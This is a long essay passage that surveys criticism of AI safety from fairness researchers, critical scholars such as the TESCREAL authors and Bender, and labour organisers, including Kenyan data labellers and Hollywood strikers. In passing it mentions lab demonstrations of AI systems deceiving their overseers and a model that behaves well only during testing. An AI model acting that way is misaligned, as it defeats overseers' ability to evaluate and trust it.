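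The driver of a Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2016 could have overridden Autopilot at any time, which is roughly what safety researchers call safe interruptibility. But the driver had come to rely on Autopilot and did not react when it failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Investigators named overreliance on automation as one of the causes.

Raji and Dobbe illustrated negative side effects, the harm a system does while pursuing some other goal, with a contest in which Netflix released viewing records so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe thought that companies sometimes know about such harms and accept them because the harm falls on other people, whereas a safety researcher might describe the loss of privacy as something the designers failed to foresee. Netflix faced a lawsuit because American law protects video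 records unusually strictly. The law on screen addiction is weaker, and that harm had yet to change what companies do.

Their third problem was scalable oversight, which arises when checking a system's work properly takes too much time or money to do often, so developers train it on a substitute. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. When American regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended without any doctor trusting Watson to advise on a patient's treatment.

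Raji and Dobbe concluded that the vocabulary of AI safety captures a range of real problems but needs "an expanded socio-technical framing" that treats the technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system. They wanted researchers to test their list of problems against actual accidents, to study the mistakes engineers make when they build and maintain systems, and to give the people affected a real chance to object. Someone who accepts these proposals can still work on AI safety, including oversight and interruption, but would also ask who is supposed to press the stop button, what that person has been told, and whether the employer checks.

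The four cases are a small sample, and they were chosen to fit three problems. Learning from past accidents works when accidents are frequent and survivable, but the accidents that worry safety researchers most would be neither. The Tesla case is still relevant to those researchers, because an off switch protects people only if someone is ready to use it in time, and users are likely to be less ready when a system seems more reliable.

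Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and now teaches at Delft University of Technology, has kept to this position. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report* from the perspective of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how organisations, as well as machines, cause accidents.

Raji's career has been similar. She says her work concerns the accountability "required for machine learning systems to be deployed safely" and better norms for testing models. She also advises the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, according to Stanford RegLab's *Deb Raji*.

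The two fields' methods are most alike in testing. Safety researchers use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and fairness researchers look for the same sort of failure but insist more on realism. Raji and colleagues repeated a complaint that some research on attacks ignores what real attackers are likely to do. They would presumably also question the realism of a laboratory demonstration in which an AI system deceives its overseers, since a result obtained under contrived conditions may not predict much about ordinary use.

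### What the FAccT statement leaves out

In June 2023, FAccT, the conference where Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit, issued a short "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". VentureBeat noted that it came a few weeks after the industry's one-sentence statement on extinction and about three months after the pause letter. The five members of FAccT's executive committee signed it and invited others to add their names. More than 250 did, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both former White House advisers on AI policy.

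The signatories welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in a way that protects fundamental rights. They wrote that their research had long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", citing biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They said tools for building a safer future already exist and called on policymakers to use them.

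The statement is mild by the standards of 2023. It doesn't mention extinction, existential risk or longtermism (7), rank present harms above future ones (1), or accuse anyone of distracting the public with talk of extinction (6). Its demands are for policymakers, not companies (8). Given the timing, readers may still take it as a rebuke to the people who had just warned of extinction, and some signatories probably meant it that way. The statement also doesn't mention loss of control, so signing it doesn't show what someone thinks about that risk.

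One reason is who signed. The signatories include Buolamwini, Gebru, Dobbe and all four contributors to the functionality paper. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who later set out their own view of AI's risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, also signed. But so did Roman Yampolskiy, who compares doubt about AI risk to climate denial, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Other signatories include Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who work on risks from advanced AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-author of the 2019 comment that called the split between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. The statement left out extinction, so people who strongly disagree about it could all sign.

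Absence from the list is even weaker evidence. Narayanan is on it, but Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning with him, are not. Margaret Mitchell isn't on it either, though she helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter and told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege. When TIME asked what about AI kept her up at night, she answered that it was "less about the technology itself and more about the culture that is creating it". That view concerns the source of the danger and is closest to the belief that the roots of harm are social (2). Someone who held it could still expect a catastrophe if she thought the culture was bad enough.

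Some signatories went further when they spoke for themselves. In December 2023 Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society and is not a fairness researcher, told US senators at a session on "risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios" that the best way to address AI's theoretical future risks was to address the harm it was doing to Americans now (according to Data & Society, 2023). She asked for enforceable rules on accountability, transparency, civil rights and data protection, and for people to have the option not to use AI.

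Her argument is more interesting than a ranking of priorities because it treats work on present harms as a way of dealing with future ones. It is persuasive where the same institution can do both. An agency that learned to audit hiring software would have staff, legal powers and routines that it could use to inspect more dangerous systems. The argument is less persuasive for dangers unlike any of today's harms. Experience with hiring software would not teach an inspector to recognise a model that behaves well only during testing.

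Statements like Haven's also reach a wider public than most fairness research, and most fairness research doesn't discuss the subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 of more than 3,500 papers from both fields as openly confrontational.

### The dispute over technical fixes

Fairness researchers disagree among themselves about how much their measurements can achieve. Some look for mathematical definitions of fairness and ways to make a model satisfy them. Others argue that a system can satisfy such a definition while the institution using it still treats people unjustly.

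The definitions conflict with one another, as in the example of the fraud program. Suppose it now covers 1,000 people in each group, and 100 people in group A and 300 in group B committed fraud. The program catches 80 percent of the fraudsters in each group, 80 people in A and 240 in B. It also wrongly accuses 10 percent of the honest claimants in each group, 90 in A and 70 in B. Honest people therefore run the same risk of accusation in either group. But an accusation is much less likely to be correct in group A, where 80 of the 170 accused are guilty (47 percent), than in group B, where 240 of 310 are (77 percent).

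Officials might prefer accusations that are equally reliable in both groups. For 77 percent of accusations in group A to be correct, the program could accuse only about 23 honest people there, or 2.6 percent, while it still accused 10 percent of honest people in group B. Honest members of group B would then be nearly four times as likely to be accused. In general, if *b* is the share of a group that committed fraud, *t* the share of fraudsters the program catches and *f* the share of honest people it accuses, the share of accusations that are correct is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *f* is above zero, this share is higher in the group with the higher *b*. An imperfect program therefore cannot have both equally reliable accusations and equal error rates unless the groups commit fraud at the same rate, so somebody has to make a political choice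 between the two standards.

The numbers also depend on records that may be wrong. If investigators have always looked harder at group B, its 30 percent rate is partly a result of that scrutiny, and neither standard would reveal the problem. Raji and colleagues make this objection to predictive policing, which they consider practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes happen "does not and will never exist".

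They also object that much fairness research assumes an unaltered model would be accurate, or at least useful, and that only its treatment of different groups needs correcting. Auditors of hiring software, for example, often check it against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law. If the software selects 50 percent of the men who apply, it should select at least 40 percent of the women. Software that picked applicants by lottery would usually pass that check. Raji and colleagues found little mention in such audits of whether the software can predict who will do the job well.

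Other objections would stand even if the data were good and the model accurate. A fraud program with equal error rates could still ruin thousands of honest people if the state gave them no quick way to appeal. Raji and Dobbe point out that training face recognition takes millions of faces, which inherently invades people's privacy, and that companies often pay data labellers poorly. Closing the gaps that *Gender Shades* measured would solve neither problem. Better accuracy on darker faces could also make the software more useful to a police force that already watches Black neighbourhoods more closely.

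There is also a good case for measurement. Before 2018 none of the three audited companies published accuracy figures for its gender classifier on the standard tests, and after the audit all three improved their classifiers. A regulator or a judge can act on an error rate more easily than on a complaint about institutions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that engineers complain that calls for justice lack the technical detail needed to act on them, and this complaint is hard to make against someone who presents error rates.

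Many fairness researchers argue on both sides of the dispute. Buolamwini and Gebru reported error rates and added that accountability should also include consent and redress, which they had not studied. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, and Barocas once argued that American anti-discrimination law would struggle with data mining, partly because decisions based on it would often be at least statistically valid. Raji and colleagues, including Selbst, cite that article as an example of the assumption they want researchers to drop.

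A researcher's position in this dispute affects what she is likely to object to in AI safety. Researchers who try to make models fairer by constraining them do much the same kind of work as alignment researchers, and may disagree with them only about which problem is urgent and how good the evidence is. The objection goes deeper for those who think a fairer model can leave an unjust police force or benefits office unchanged, because a model that reliably did what its owners wanted would also leave such institutions unchanged.

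## Critical theorists and scholars of science and technology

Fairness researchers who find that a program wrongly accuses too many people can ask its maker to correct it. Jenna Burrell, who is affiliated with the research institute Data & Society, worried that discussions of algorithms focused so much on sharing out money or opportunities fairly that they neglected another problem. She was alarmed that automated decisions were replacing people's power to decide for themselves.

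Critical theorists and scholars of science and technology ask similar questions about AI safety: who has the authority to define danger, who funds that authority, and why so many people treat one future as inevitable. Many of them also doubt the field's forecasts, but their main objection would still apply if the forecasts were right.

### The authority to define risk

Burrell and her colleague Jacob Metcalf edited a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power, published in April 2024. In their *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power"*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. In their view, the ability to shape talk about AI is a form of power that computer scientists have no room to name within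 their field.

Part of their evidence was personal experience. Both editors and two contributors discussed the issue in a 2024 podcast with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Burrell had gathered papers that struggled to find a publisher, and Metcalf recalled that earlier reviewers often found them too negative about the AI community or too quick to generalise about people. He took these comments as pressure not to write explicitly about power. Some of the comments may also have been fair, because attributing an ideology to a community requires evidence that its members hold it.

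Hendrix gave a good example of how a question can determine what counts as a danger. Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his AI forums to estimate the probability of doom. A civil-rights lawyer could have answered or declined, but Schumer had already chosen which danger to estimate. If he had asked how often benefits programs wrongly cut people off, different guests would have been the experts.

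Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views that crowds out. Burrell, who has a computer science degree herself, warned against letting technologists make all the decisions just because the subject is complicated. She suggested that if technologists are the only people who can regulate a technology, perhaps it should not be used in so many domains.

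None of this depends on the odds of catastrophe. Even if the chance were one in ten, somebody would have to decide whether to slow the companies down, take them over or trust them, and the people affected could reasonably claim a part in that decision. But a flawed process can still produce a true belief. In 1974 two unelected chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, correctly warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer.

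The group also objects that AGI has come to be presented as the only possible future. Émile Torres, a philosopher who contributed to the issue, finds almost nothing in the literature behind AGI about what the future should look like to indigenous communities, Muslims, feminists or disabled people. Burrell would return to ordinary engineering rather than propose a rival utopia. In ordinary engineering, people apply a tool to a specific problem, such as diagnosing disease, and she argues that a single-purpose tool is easier to understand and control. A safety researcher who wants nobody to build superintelligence could accept that argument unchanged.

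### The epistemic culture of AI safety

The fullest account of how AI safety gained its influence, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), appeared in the same issue. It examines how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. The study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to effective altruist and longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed had noticed people with these interests at AI events, where they formed a tight cluster outside the mainstream, and she wanted to see what so much money would do for them. She also asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, and they decided it would at least show how a hype cycle works.

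Ahmed and her colleagues use "epistemic community" for a group with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four sites where the AI safety community produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography based on observing such sites.

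They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how to do the most good. These persuade her to make a career of reducing risks from AI, so she takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she realises the community that guided her decisions also shapes what industry, academics and politicians think about AI.

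Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the AI safety community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and that its members keep their influence because they are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The community carried on after FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund dissolved, which suggests that it did not depend on one donor.

On the podcast, Ahmed also said that some professors had used Future Fund grants to buy a semester off teaching and saw them as ordinary grants, without asking what project the donor was pursuing. The philosopher Molly Crockett had asked her whether the community disclosed its funding as researchers do when the tobacco industry pays them. Ahmed answered that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out or play down a connection to effective altruism. She did not say how common this was.

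The study covers only one community, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out AI ethics, which also has its own conferences, funders and standard reading. A community's closeness makes its members' agreement weaker evidence, though it does not show that they are wrong. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average is only as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are as informative as about 2. Recruiting more people who read the same forum therefore adds very little evidence, and so does adding more critics who get their picture of AI safety from the same few essays.

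People close to AI safety have made similar observations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* acknowledges a risk of monoculture and proposes a remedy that Ahmed and her colleagues did not, a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders could challenge them.

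### The TESCREAL thesis

While Ahmed and her colleagues traced how the ideas travel, Gebru and Torres (2024) asked where they came from. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, also in the special issue, they argued that the values behind the pursuit of AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. Torres spent ten years in the movement they describe, partly working on AI safety, and coined the acronym. It stands for seven ideologies:

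- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings;
- extropianism, an especially optimistic form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will set off runaway change;
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe;
- rationalism, an online and Bay Area community devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism; and
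- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres start with the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to stop others, sometimes by forced sterilisation. They call this the first wave. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which would let parents choose their children's traits, so the state would no longer need to control breeding. They link eugenics to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia, which has published a simplified version of the paper's data, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s.

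A movement's adoption of a thirty-year-old word is weak evidence of descent, but there is better evidence. The 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" listed "dysgenic" pressures among these risks. This was the old eugenic fear that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would make the problem irrelevant. In 2023, Microsoft researchers who reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 took a definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, which also asserted that average IQ differs between racial groups. These examples show that some eugenic ideas about intelligence survived in the literature on AGI, but not how many people who work on AGI believe them.

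Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged directly from the movement. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had long been involved in it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that AI will destroy humanity, helped DeepMind get started. Torres thinks the profit motive fully explains most companies but is at most half the explanation for these, because their founders wanted AGI before Google and Microsoft saw money in it.

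This is a plausible account of why particular people founded particular companies. Torres also claims that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now", which is much harder to accept. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. So both the ambition to build such machines and the fear of them are older than the transhumanist movement, although the movement may explain why rich investors took them up.

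Torres then argues that its members use ordinary words misleadingly. They take "humanity" to mean our species and its descendants, including beings that technology has radically altered. By their definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction, and an existential catastrophe could include people staying as they are. Torres calls them "pro-extinctionists" in the everyday sense of the word.

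The ambiguity is real, and politicians who hear the term "existential risk" may not know about it. But it doesn't matter to someone who fears that machines will kill everyone now alive, since that would be extinction by either definition. Torres also said that even the most extreme doomers want AGI "as soon as possible". That is hard to reconcile with *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which found that roughly two-thirds of alignment researchers seem to support pausing or slowing AI development. The effective altruists surveyed were also lukewarm about longtermism.

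Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They write that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people building them use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. This is the weakest part of the argument, because discriminatory systems do not need such an origin. IBM and Face++ did not emerge from the TESCREAL movement, yet their products did badly on darker-skinned women in Gebru's own audit with Buolamwini. Unrepresentative training data could produce the same result whatever a company's founders believed.

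Torres concedes that many employees of AI companies reject these views or don't know how close their own views are to them, and has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of them. Bristow and colleagues noted the same uncertainty. The thesis therefore concerns founders, funders and the choice of AGI as a goal, and a reader cannot infer from it what a particular safety researcher believes.

The TESCREAL label is also too broad. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asked whether it is informative at all. The reading list on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page covers both "doomers", who fear AI, and effective accelerationists, who want it developed faster. Torres could answer that both groups regard AGI as the pivotal event in history, but we still could not predict from the label alone whether someone wants to ban AGI or speed it up.

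The most general reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues note that a community can have objectionable origins and develop in valuable directions. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a conception, which is a particular account of what justice requires. The TESCREAL ideas belong to one conception of AI safety, in which AGI has a special place in human history, and people can reject that conception while still accepting the concept of AI safety.

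DAIR's reading list includes a good parallel, an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation, but that does not make a correlation between skin tone and a program's errors false.

The origins of an idea matter more when outsiders have to take somebody's word for it. An expert who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent is asking for trust, so it is reasonable to ask who trained her and what future she hopes for. Those questions matter less for an experiment that her opponents can rerun. Origins also matter when people choose goals, because they can't decide by experiment whether to build AGI. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and a reader could accept this advice while rejecting the whole genealogy.

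### Criti-hype, the "schism" and *The AI Con*

Another line of criticism is that warnings about AI can help the companies that sell it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, set out the idea of criti-hype in a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong". Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a company's claims about what its product can do but treats those abilities as harmful instead of good. For example, if an advertising firm boasts that its software can change how people vote, a critic who warns that it is doing so supports the boast, and the firm can show the warning to its customers. Vinsel drew on the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to fears of AGI.

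The term "criti-hype" describes how critics can lend support to a false claim. The label cannot show that a claim is false, so it is more useful to ask where the evidence came from. A warning that relies on a company's press release deserves suspicion, but the charge of criti-hype fails once independent testers have found the same dangerous ability. Vinsel has also criticised his own field. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports his complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which are not causing those harms. A paper on the ideology behind AGI is arguably an example.

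Emily Bender, the linguist who helped write "Stochastic Parrots", published "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical" in July 2023, after two journalists asked her about the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Bender rejected the word "schism" because she denied that the two groups had ever belonged together. In the opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, she contrasted people who study the actual harms of automation with those whose fears come from "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue".

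Bender is right that scholars of race, gender and technology did not branch off from transhumanism, and the two communities grew up largely among different people. But we can't infer from their separate histories which group is right, or whether both are. Bristow and colleagues quote Bender's argument that AI will probably hurt the rest of the world before it hurts elites. This may explain why some rich people worry about extinction more than about wrongful arrests, but it has no bearing on whether extinction is likely. They report that in her essay she traced all the concerns of AI safety to eugenics and saw nothing of value in them. Gebru and Torres's paper makes no such claim about everyone in the field.

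Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this sort of confrontation as useful because it can expose how communities decide who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics. They also warn that it can turn into oversimplification, as when critics attribute malign intent to the founders of AI safety.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, extended the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for a mix of different technologies, and want people to ask what a given product automates, how it has been evaluated and who benefits. They argue that the boosters who promise abundance and the doomers who predict extinction are alike, because both tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful and inevitable. They recommend ridicule as a defence against hype, along with regulation, collective bargaining and a refusal to use products that don't deserve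 trust.

Assessing the products one at a time is sensible, since a benefits formula and a chatbot fail in different ways. The comparison of boosters and doomers fits a company that advertises its product's power by warning about it. It fits less well when a scientist with nothing to sell asks governments to ban superintelligence, because she would have no reason to campaign if she thought it would arrive whatever governments did.

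### How these beliefs reached other critics

The belief that AI safety rests on an objectionable ideology (7) started in this group. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had put it into their 2023 reply to the pause letter before the special issue appeared. Newspapers and magazines then spread it, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, lists pieces in the Financial Times, Wired and Prospect. It reached labour activism partly because DAIR studies both subjects. According to TIME, one track of its research concerns the industry's poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, and the other concerns the ideological roots of the pursuit of AGI.

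The claim that talk of extinction serves companies, which is half of belief 6, owes much to Vinsel's notion of criti-hype, a term Raji and colleagues borrowed for their paper on systems that don't work. The idea that harms have social roots (belief 2) is older. STS scholars have generally assumed it for decades, and fairness researchers such as Raji and Dobbe adopted it when they asked for a "socio-technical" account of accidents.

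The half of belief 4 that holds AGI to be an incoherent goal also belongs here. Gebru and Torres object that nobody can develop safety protocols for a system that has no defined task. They could make the same objection if AGI were possible, and it would then be more urgent. Doubt about what AI can do (3) is common in the group, but the group's argument about authority does not depend on it.

### Study, reform or refusal

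Some scholars study AI safety without saying whether the fears behind it are justified. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott observe that effective altruism has many detractors but few people have studied how it works as philanthropy. They compared its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that claims to technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify what they do. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) likewise treats extinction as the scenario around which AI safety formed as a field, "regardless of the likelihood" that it will happen.

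Reformers want to change how institutions build and use AI. "No-one is saying we should stop building technology," Burrell told Hendrix, referring to the special issue. She pointed to European data protection law, which lets people who object to an automated decision ask for a human to review it. Metcalf's article in the issue describes a difficulty with public participation. Social scientists' methods for learning what a community needs work locally, but the makers of a large language model claim that it suits everyone. He and his co-authors did not claim to have a solution.

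In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. They want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how societies embed AI, because they think any AI future will have to emerge from those conditions. Their position allows for fears about people coming to depend on AI for important decisions.

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis in the history and philosophy of science, Johnson (2026) proposes reforming the tests. She found that one of Google's early language models gave divergent answers about family when she changed "important" to "unimportant" in a question, so a single score can hide whose values a model expresses. She developed her own benchmark during a year's internship at Google.

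Others would refuse AI on principle. Bender asks people who say they know how to use AI carefully what example they are setting. The most developed case for refusal is *Resisting AI* (2022) by Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, who calls his approach anti-fascist. He argues that machine learning sorts people by statistical pattern, and that institutions short of money use the sorting to decide whom to exclude. In his view, better data or fairer models would not help, because the harm comes from the sorting itself. He wants workers' and people's councils to decide which technologies to keep.

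McQuillan's argument doesn't depend on whether AI is weak or powerful, since a program that works well may exclude people more efficiently. His argument is strongest for welfare offices and border controls, where systems are often meant to turn people away. It is weaker for diagnosis, Burrell's example of a good use, where patients have to be sorted correctly to get treated. McQuillan and a safety campaigner who wants to stop the largest training runs might oppose the same data centre for different reasons.

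Marxist critics locate the danger in capital. The best-known version of this argument is by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued in 2017 that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence pursuing one goal regardless of the harm to humanity, they are imagining a company. A firm under competitive pressure also maximises a number, ignores damage that it doesn't pay for, and resists anyone who tries to stop it. On this reading, people who fear AI have transferred their fear of the existing economic system to a machine, and the remedy is to control capital.

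The comparison may explain why the story appeals to executives, but it doesn't show that the machine would be safe. If companies already behave this way, more capable machines could make those companies harder to restrain, and a machine trained to serve a company's goal might behave the same way. Some Marxists treat advanced AI as a real possibility. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether AGI would let capital dispense with human workers altogether.

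*Power and politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to another special issue, rejects the idea of AI as an unstoppable "megamachine" and places it within capitalist relations that people can change. Bahrami (2025), in *AIgemony*, also writes about domination, but considers AI's form of it unstable and doubts that it automatically benefits the ruling elite. If he is right, even the owners of AI could lose control of it.

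Marxists are probably a minority among critical scholars of AI. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) searched the full text of 300 articles and found that words related to class occurred mostly in one distinct subfield. Scholars outside it may share its view of capitalism, but few of them write about AI in terms of class.

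## Labour organisers

Critical scholars ask who should decide how institutions use AI. Trade unions can influence some of those decisions, because a union with a contract can make an employer negotiate over them. In 2023 the Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, rejected the idea that AI's effects were "inevitable or pre-determined", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. Kung Feng, who studied unions' public statements on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, found "a lot of cohesion around worker voice", meaning that workers should have a say in how employers use the technology.

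Unions agree much less about the technology itself. Data centres bring work to electricians, while chatbots may take it away from call-centre staff. "There is no single voice for labor," Arthur Wheaton of Cornell University told Bomey (2026) for *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. The people who produce AI's training data have other complaints, and many of them have no union contract.

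### Data workers in Kenya

Technology companies usually need people to label examples by hand before they can train a model to recognise a pedestrian or refuse an obscene request. They often buy this work, along with social media moderation, from outsourcing firms in poorer countries. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers at Sama, one such firm in Nairobi, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that made ChatGPT safer for its users.

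That May, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Richard Mathenge, one of its organisers, made a documentary about the union's origins at Sama. He made it for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Gebru's institute, DAIR, is one of the project's partners.

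A second group, the Data Labelers Association, grew out of a conversation with a researcher. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller who had to classify pictures of dead people, learned from Berhan Taye of Stanford that his working conditions were unlawful. At the end of 2023 he and nine others formed a collective. They wanted to start a trade union but found it difficult in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the association instead. It offers workers legal help, among other services.

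In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua of the association explained why it was needed. She said a labeller could work a full month without pay and have nobody to report it to. Public discussion of "platform workers" was usually about delivery riders and Uber drivers, so labellers had to explain who they were before they could ask for anything.

Subcontracting makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) explains that outsourcing firms must deliver a lot of work quickly or risk losing the contract, and that they pass this pressure on to their staff. Olubunmi, a Nigerian, moderated TikTok videos in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance, and her death led several worker groups to protest together. Firms often apply the pressure through automated scoring. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s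 Content Moderators* includes testimony that moderators could lose money for missing their targets even when the posts they had to judge were complex and unclear.

Organisers therefore want companies to answer for working conditions at their subcontractors, which is a strong version of belief 8. Kinyua told the AI Now Institute that when moderators sued Meta, it argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case because it was not registered in Kenya. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, but the case was still going on when she spoke. Members of the moderators' union also helped to write Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues (2025), *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. A worker who knows only the subcontractor's name can't sue the client, so such a map has an obvious legal use.

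These groups don't want the work to disappear. In 2026, while Meta was withdrawing from Kenya, the Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator surveyed workers about their pay and conditions. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes one who had labelled data for eight years and would gain little from a boycott of AI. The Standard (2026) reported that Kenyan groups, including the association and the moderators' union, instead sought an international convention on decent platform work at that year's International Labour Conference. Scholars like McQuillan, by contrast, would refuse some uses of AI altogether.

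The organisers' published demands cover wages, contracts, mental health and legal responsibility, but not AGI or loss of control. DAIR's involvement does not show what the organisers think about those two subjects, since a moderator can make a film with its support without endorsing Gebru's views on ideology.

### Bargaining over replacement and supervision

The best-known bargaining over AI took place in Hollywood. Film and television writers went on strike on 2 May 2023, and actors joined them on 14 July. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, said on the 46th day of the joint strikes that workers feared technology would make them "earn less" (Bloomberg Law, *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*, 2023).

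The writers feared this because, under their union's contract, a writer earns less for rewriting a script than for writing one from scratch. A studio could therefore use a chatbot to produce a first draft, however bad, and hire a writer at the lower rate to make it usable. The contract that ended the writers' 148-day strike addressed this. Under its terms, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot use AI-generated material to undermine a writer's credit. Studios must tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot force them to use AI. A writer may still use it if the studio agrees.

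Actors feared digital copies of themselves. The agreement that ended their strike in November 2023 required consent and payment for digital replicas. Video-game performers, who belong to the same union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike over AI in July 2024 and ratified a new agreement a year later. It requires companies to obtain consent for a replica and disclose how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike so that an employer can't break the strike with replicas, a protection they would need only if replicas could do some of their work.

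In other workplaces, the argument is about supervision as much as replacement. National Nurses United has protested against automated shift handovers and against hospital software that affects staffing by calculating how many hours of nursing a patient needs. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reported the nurses' argument that these systems miss things an experienced nurse would see. The union has made some hospitals negotiate over the software but has not kept the systems out altogether. In San Francisco, Nicolle Pillion, who takes calls from patients with urgent symptoms, told CBS News that "emotion recognition" software interrupts her with pop-ups about her tone of voice (*California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*).

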